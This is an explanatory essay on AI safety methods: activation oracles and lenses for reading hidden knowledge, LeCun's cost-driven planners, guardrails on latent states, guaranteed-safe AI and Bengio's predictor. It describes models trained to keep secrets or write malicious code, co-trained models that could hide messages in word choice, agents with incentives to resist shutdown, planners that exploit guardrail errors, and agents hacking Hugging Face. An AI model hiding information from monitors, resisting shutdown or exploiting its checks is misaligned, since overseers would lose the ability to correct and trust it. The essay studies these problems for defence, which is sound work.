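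Newer tools answer any question, which brings them much closer to R(z, q). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and near the start of the network the program adds an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

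new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions such as "Is this statement true?" and exercises in predicting nearby text. Training took only 10 hours on one H100 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On another model, which followed hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. These tests are more relevant to ELK than the one with quirky models because the models' text didn't reveal the secrets, so an oracle that only worked out what a reader of that text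 would believe should have failed. However, the secrets were simple, and 21% is far too low to rely on.

Oracles also learn from questions that people can already answer, so ARC's worry about harder questions applies to them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes information being present in an activation from an oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that something is absent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed,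 in case the oracle favours the one it read last.

### Translation without human labels

Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, trained a natural language autoencoder without the human answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. By the researchers' measures, the descriptions became more informative during training.

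This avoids the problem in the table of cases, since there are no human labels for a simulator to imitate. It also resembles proposals ARC received that reward a reporter for helping a second model, most often to guess the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample was that two models trained together could develop a hidden code, passing information through word choice or punctuation while the sentences themselves are false. Bogdan and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations, but descriptions containing such a code could read just as plausibly. Researchers could check for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and testing whether the second model still rebuilds the activations. If the accuracy drops sharply, some of the information was in the wording rather than the meaning.

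In July 2026 Anthropic published another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its Jacobian lens adds one matrix to the logit lens:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer affects the final activations at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens therefore lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if the model never says them in this conversation. Murphy and Brostow's word directions for Qwen3-VL were of a similar kind.

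In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise displayed, which is causal evidence that these representations affect behaviour.

The lens covers only part of what a model represents. The basic version finds only concepts with single-token names, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the representations that the lens finds. Knowledge about a tampered camera could lie outside those representations. And because the lens shows what a model is disposed to say, its readout might also be reassuring if the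 model had learned to call the diamond "safe" whenever it looked safe.

### Images, video and separate world models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. Roger and colleagues' four datasets consist of code and prose, and Karvonen and colleagues studied language models reading text. The introduction to Anthropic's July paper includes one lens readout from a picture, which shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising a face. This suggests that the lens can work on images, but it doesn't show whether the lens works on misleading ones.

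Chereddy did study video, but with only two bowling clips, one showing a strike and the other a ball in the gutter. A 12-layer network labelled both "bowling". A probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy rightly treats as a failure, since any two clips differ in many superficial ways. The difference between the two sets of activations more than tripled between layer 5 and the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the network computing whether the throw succeeded. With a single pair of clips, the increase could equally reflect any other difference between them. The clips also weren't deceptive, because anyone watching could see what had happened.

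Applying these tools to a separate world model takes more than running them on new data. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it studies, and the Jacobian lens needs a list of words the model can produce. V-JEPA 2 outputs only vectors, so a copy of it couldn't answer questions, and it has no word list for the lens to use. A researcher would have to connect its latent states to language with another network, probably trained on captions. But a caption is a person's account of what the footage shows, so it is the same kind of label that fails to rule out a human simulator.

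*Grounded World Model* (2026) has roughly this structure. A predictor takes the current frame and a series of actions, and computes the latent state of the future video clip. A fixed network, trained earlier to match videos with text, then places that prediction and a written goal in the same space, so that a planner can compare them. Making predictions comparable with language is a useful step towards a reporter, a component that states what the world model knows. But that network learned to match text with how clips look. It will probably rate a predicted clip of a diamond on a pedestal as a good match for "the diamond is on the pedestal", whether the diamond is real or a picture in front of the lens.

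As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of a reporter on a separate video world model with tampered footage. A simulator would make such a test possible because it records where every object is. Researchers could train a world model in a simulated vault that includes some tampering, then train a reporter to read the model's latent state using only scenes without tampering. They would test this reporter after actions that put a picture in front of the camera, and compare it with a second reporter that receives only the predicted footage. If both said the diamond was still there equally often when it was gone, access to the latent state would not have helped the first reporter detect that it was missing. A probe trained on the simulator's records could then show whether the latent state lacked information about the diamond's location or the reporter had failed to use it.

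## Giving a planner goals defined over learned concepts

A truthful reporter would let people check a plan before a robot carries it out. The planner also needs a goal, and usually some limits, that a program can evaluate for every predicted state. People think about goals and limits using concepts such as people, distance and injury, but a planner that works in latent states has only vectors, so someone has to connect the vectors to the concepts. Yann LeCun's design for autonomous machines, which he presents as a safer alternative to language models, depends heavily on this connection.

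### Behaviour driven by costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into modules. A perception module turns sensor readings into a latent state. An actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts the state s[t] after each one. A cost module gives every predicted state a number C(s), which LeCun compares to discomfort. The plan's total cost is

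F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can use gradients to change the actions in ways that lower F. Like V-JEPA 2's planner, it plans again after carrying out the first action or the first few.

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Designers write the intrinsic cost, IC, and nothing the agent learns can alter it. LeCun's suggestions for its terms include dangerous heat, a low battery and the pain of nearby humans. The trainable cost, TC, is a critic, a network that learns from stored experience to predict later intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, its training minimises

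(IC of the state δ steps later − TC of the state now)²

With a good critic, a 10-step rollout can take account of a danger 50 steps ahead.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. Language models, by contrast, learn to refuse from examples. In Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview, LeCun argues that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour because its training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts. The guardrails of an "objective-driven" system, his name for this design, would apply each time it plans, including in situations its designers never tested.

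He made the same case at Meta. In a talk included in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning. His company, AMI Labs, now describes planning "subject to safety guardrails". According to an article from the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun expects the technology to be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from AI agents, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

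LeCun was responding to incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable", in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. That is a good argument for better sandboxes, but it doesn't show that a cost-driven planner would have behaved better, because such a planner also does what its objectives specify. V-JEPA 2's planner doesn't test the claim either, since its cost has no safety term.

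### How a fixed cost can lose its influence

In the 2022 paper, costs are added together, so a large enough saving on one can outweigh any other. Suppose each second of travel costs 1 and passing close to a person costs 5. If passing close to someone saves 8 seconds, it lowers the total by 3, and the robot does it. A hard constraint against passing close to people would rule this out however much time it saved. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to" suggests constraints of this kind, which would be an improvement on a sum.

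The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and a module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the current task. The configurator could therefore lower the weight of a term for human pain almost to zero without changing the term itself. To make a guardrail permanent, designers would have to fix its weight as well as the term.

Planning is also slow, so in LeCun's design the agent trains a policy to imitate the plans it has found. In this reactive mode, the agent acts from the policy alone, without using the world model or the cost. The guardrail then affects its actions only through the examples the policy learned from, which puts the agent in much the same position as a language model that learned to refuse from examples. Developers could check the policy's actions against the guardrail before the robot carries them out, but this would take up some of the time the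 policy saves.

### Byrnes's objection

These problems have fairly simple engineering fixes, but deciding what to write in the intrinsic cost is harder. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but argues that nobody knows how to write costs that would give a capable agent safe motives.

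Some of the terms LeCun suggests could make an agent harder to control. An agent that plans to avoid a low battery has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power, and a curious agent has a reason to resist anyone who keeps it from exploring. According to Byrnes, removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives, because an agent can't design anything after someone switches it off.

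The paper also proposes costs that would encourage kindness, but describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and developers would then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. The agent would look for situations that score well. A scene of people strapped to beds and kept on heroin, thanking the machine for the next dose, might get close to the best score. So might a film that the agent has edited until its textures trigger the network. Freezing the network ensures that the same input always gets the same score, but that score can still be wrong.

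The planner evaluates plans using two learned models. The frozen network uses people's existing ratings to predict how they would rate new scenes, and the critic uses past costs to predict future ones. The search favours plans that either model overrates.

Byrnes says this implementation is a guess. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost receives the latent state instead of video frames, which would prevent some tricks with textures. It would also make mistakes harder to notice, because raters can't read a latent state the way they can look at a frame. The objection doesn't rule out safe costs. Byrnes thinks human kindness proves that some mechanism can work, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to the post, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet the objection. The worry is strongest for agents that can invent technology or influence people,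 because they have far more ways to satisfy a badly written cost than a factory arm does.

### Two metres from a person

Even a limit with no moral content is hard to attach to a latent state. Take a warehouse robot that must never come within two metres of a person. The designer wants

distance to the nearest person ≥ 2 m

but the planner can't use the real distance. Developers therefore train a network D to estimate it from the latent state z, and the planner enforces

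D(z) ≥ 2 at every step of the rollout

Here are some invented readings:

| Situation during the route | Real distance | D(z) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker stands in the aisle | 1.5 m | 1.6 | rejects the route |
| A worker crouches behind a pallet | 1.5 m | 2.3 | accepts it |
| A worker is about to step out of a side aisle | 1.0 m | 2.8 | accepts it |
| A life-size poster of a worker hangs on a shelf | nobody there | 1.5 | rejects it |

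The latent state may omit the crouching worker, or D may fail to recognise the posture. In the third row, D may have read the predicted state correctly, but the world model didn't predict the step. An engineer can read the program and confirm that the limit is 2, but can't check the rest of the guardrail this way because both z and D are learned.

Searching makes the guardrail weaker than its test results suggest. Suppose D misses 5% of the routes that pass too close to someone. If the planner considers n such routes and D's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

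1 − 0.95ⁿ

This chance is 64% for 20 routes and more than 99% for 100. The routes that pass close to people are often the shortest, so the planner will probably choose one that gets through. In practice, similar routes tend to produce similar errors, so the chance would rise more slowly with the number of routes. Requiring D(z) ≥ 3 would leave a margin for small misreadings, but wouldn't protect a worker whom the latent state omits.

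Researchers have built guardrails along these lines for language-model agents. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a recurrent world model to predict the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. From that state, it estimates the immediate hazard and the risk building up over the series of actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on world-model predictions didn't steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Guardrails of this kind could also stop agents from completing their tasks, and they took much more computation. The results show that adding a predictive guardrail doesn't guarantee greater safety, though they are only indirect evidence about robots that plan in latent states.

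### The pointers problem

The two-metre rule exists because people don't want to be hurt, so even a perfect distance detector would measure a substitute for what they care about. In a 2020 post, John Wentworth called the underlying difficulty the pointers problem. He argues that people's values depend on things in their models of the world that they can't observe directly, not on sensor readings. For example, parents want their child to be safe, and a convincing video of a safe child wouldn't give them that. For a machine to pursue the child's safety, something has to link the parents' concept of it to the right part of the machine's model.

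Let X stand for the things in a person's model that matter to them, and u(X) for how much they value each possible state of those things. A developer could attach the goal in several places:

| What the planner maximises | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| a score computed from sensor readings | the planner interferes with the sensors |
| the person's own estimate of u(X) | the planner misleads the person |
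| u applied to the matching parts of the machine's model | the match is wrong |

The last option is the right one, but training data may not settle which part of the model matches it. If every worker in the warehouse wears a high-visibility vest, "no person within two metres" and "no vest within two metres" fit the recordings equally well. The two goals differ once a visitor comes in without a vest. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the developer has to choose the model's concept of a person over its concept of a vest.

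Sometimes a person's goal involves a concept that matches nothing in the world model. For example, a person may want to keep a family ghost happy, but an accurate model of the house contains no ghost. A machine could instead serve the wish for comfort or tradition behind the request, but it would have to interpret what the person values.

### When the model's concepts change

A correct match can also stop working when the model improves, a problem described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects that its model uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal refers to these states or objects and a better model replaces them, the goal may become undefined. The agent then can't plan until the goal is redefined in terms of the new model.

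De Blanc explored ways of translating the goal. One is to look for the correspondence between old and new states that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, and then to give each new state the value of the old states it corresponds to. Suppose the robot's old model had just two states for an aisle, "occupied" with a cost of 10 and "empty" with a cost of 0. The new model makes finer distinctions:

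| State in the new model | Corresponding state in the old model | Inherited cost |
|---|---|---|
| person in view | occupied | 10 |
| moving trolley, no person | occupied with probability 0.6 | 6 |
| person hidden behind a shelf | empty | 0 |
| nothing there | empty | 0 |

The translation preserves the old model's mistakes. The robot now represents the hidden person, but its goal doesn't include avoiding them, and it still avoids trolleys. To fix this, someone has to decide that the old goal was always about people, because neither model contains that information.

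Retraining a world model can break a guardrail even if the learned concepts stay the same. For example, a latent state might consist of two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the distance to the nearest shelf, with a guardrail that stops the robot when the first number is small. With a person 1 metre away and a shelf 4 metres away, the state is (1, 4) and the robot stops. If the encoder is retrained from a new random start, it might put the distances in the opposite order. The state is then (4, 1), so the guardrail reads 4 and the robot drives on. The new world model can be just as accurate, because a loss such as V-JEPA 2's sums the differences over all the numbers and doesn't depend on their order. In a real network the change would usually be more complicated than a swap, and smaller updates might shift the guardrail's readings gradually.

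This makes it less reassuring that LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable. His agent can keep adjusting its world model while it acts. If those updates also change the latent states, an unchanged cost function can end up penalising something different.

Developers can freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2. The meaning of each vector then stays fixed, but the encoder can't learn to represent a hazard it originally missed. Developers can also keep the original recordings with their measured distances, run them through the new encoder and retrain D, which works for situations like the recorded ones. Goals given as photographs need no new labels, since the new encoder can process the same photograph. However, the planner looks for states close to the photograph's vectors, and retraining the encoder may change which mistakes count as close. A robot that used to treat a fallen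 cup as far from the goal might now accept it.

### Proving that a controller is safe

LeCun's actor searches for plans that score well under learned costs. Other researchers would put an independent check between prediction and action. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The result could be a limit such as

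P(harm | controller, world model) ≤ ε

The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof concerns the effects of the controller's outputs. The world model should be easier to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from opaque learned networks, through models that experts have audited, to models with a proven link to the laws of physics. In an audited model, each person's position could be a named variable, and the two-metre rule could refer to it directly.

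The guarantee depends on the specification covering the harms that matter and on the world model being accurate about them. If the model's probability of harm for this controller can be wrong by at most δ, then

P(harm in reality) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the verifier proves that the robot will hit someone on at most one trip in a million (ε). If the model's estimate of the risk that a worker steps into the aisle can be too low by one in a thousand (δ), the real guarantee is only about one in a thousand. A better proof lowers ε but doesn't affect δ. Perception causes a similar problem, since a robot has to estimate each person's position from its sensors. The proof covers errors in those estimates only if the world model includes them.

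Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof applies only to a symbolic model, and he doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models for the most worrying threats. Predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm people, for instance, would require a very detailed model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues would represent uncertainty explicitly, including uncertainty that can't be given a single probability. A proof that holds for many possible worlds is more likely to hold in the real one, but it is harder to find and may allow only very cautious behaviour.

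The framework looks much more practical for a warehouse. Engineers could fence off the aisles and specify that the robot moves only while the gates are closed. The proof would need a model of the gates, the brakes and the control software, but not a learned concept of a person. This works because the engineers have replaced the concept with something they can measure, which isn't possible where people and robots share the floor.

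### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also helped to develop a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of such goals to two common kinds of training. A model trained to imitate people may learn human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for the effects of its outputs learns to steer events. Their proposed predictor would avoid both kinds of training.

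Its training data distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can appear as a fact. A statement from a flat-Earth website appears only as a record that the website made the claim at a certain time. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. For a statement y and a context x, the answer should approximate

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, training data)

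The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" is thus separate from "Would a viewer say that the diamond is in the vault?" This distinction would help with the reporter problem only if the factual wording kept its meaning on subjects where the data contain few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing, and they acknowledge that the network could hold knowledge it can't express in words.

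A predictor might learn to influence events so that its predictions come true. To prevent this, developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. They could add later results to a new predictor's dataset, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor could forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for those effects.

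Separate code, which people can audit, would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, it would compare the probability of harm if it releases the answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds it, p₀:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

For p₁ = 0.4% and p₀ = 0.1%, the result is about 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the code would withhold the answer.

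The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group all possible predictors by their training loss and weight each by how likely it is before training begins, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C at most 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

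Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and very few predictors would make exactly those errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the consequences of a prediction. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound gives no probability until someone estimates R and C for a real network. If the features that make a network predict well also encouraged hidden planning, C could be large. The design is also unfinished. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't provide a complete algorithm, and the predictor can't just start as an existing language model.

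The theorem wouldn't protect the worker behind the pallet. Bengio and colleagues address whether the predictor has aims of its own, and they exclude mistakes due to limited data or computation. One such mistake about where the worker is could cause an injury.

The strongest practical objection is that people want systems that act. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail inside an agent, but their guarantee doesn't cover the safety of such agents. If the surrounding code searched thousands of plans for the lowest predicted harm, it would tend to choose plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if the predictor is honest. Developers could reduce this effect by having the predictor check only a few plans from a simple, separate program. The agent would then find fewer good plans, and competitors without this limit might get more done.
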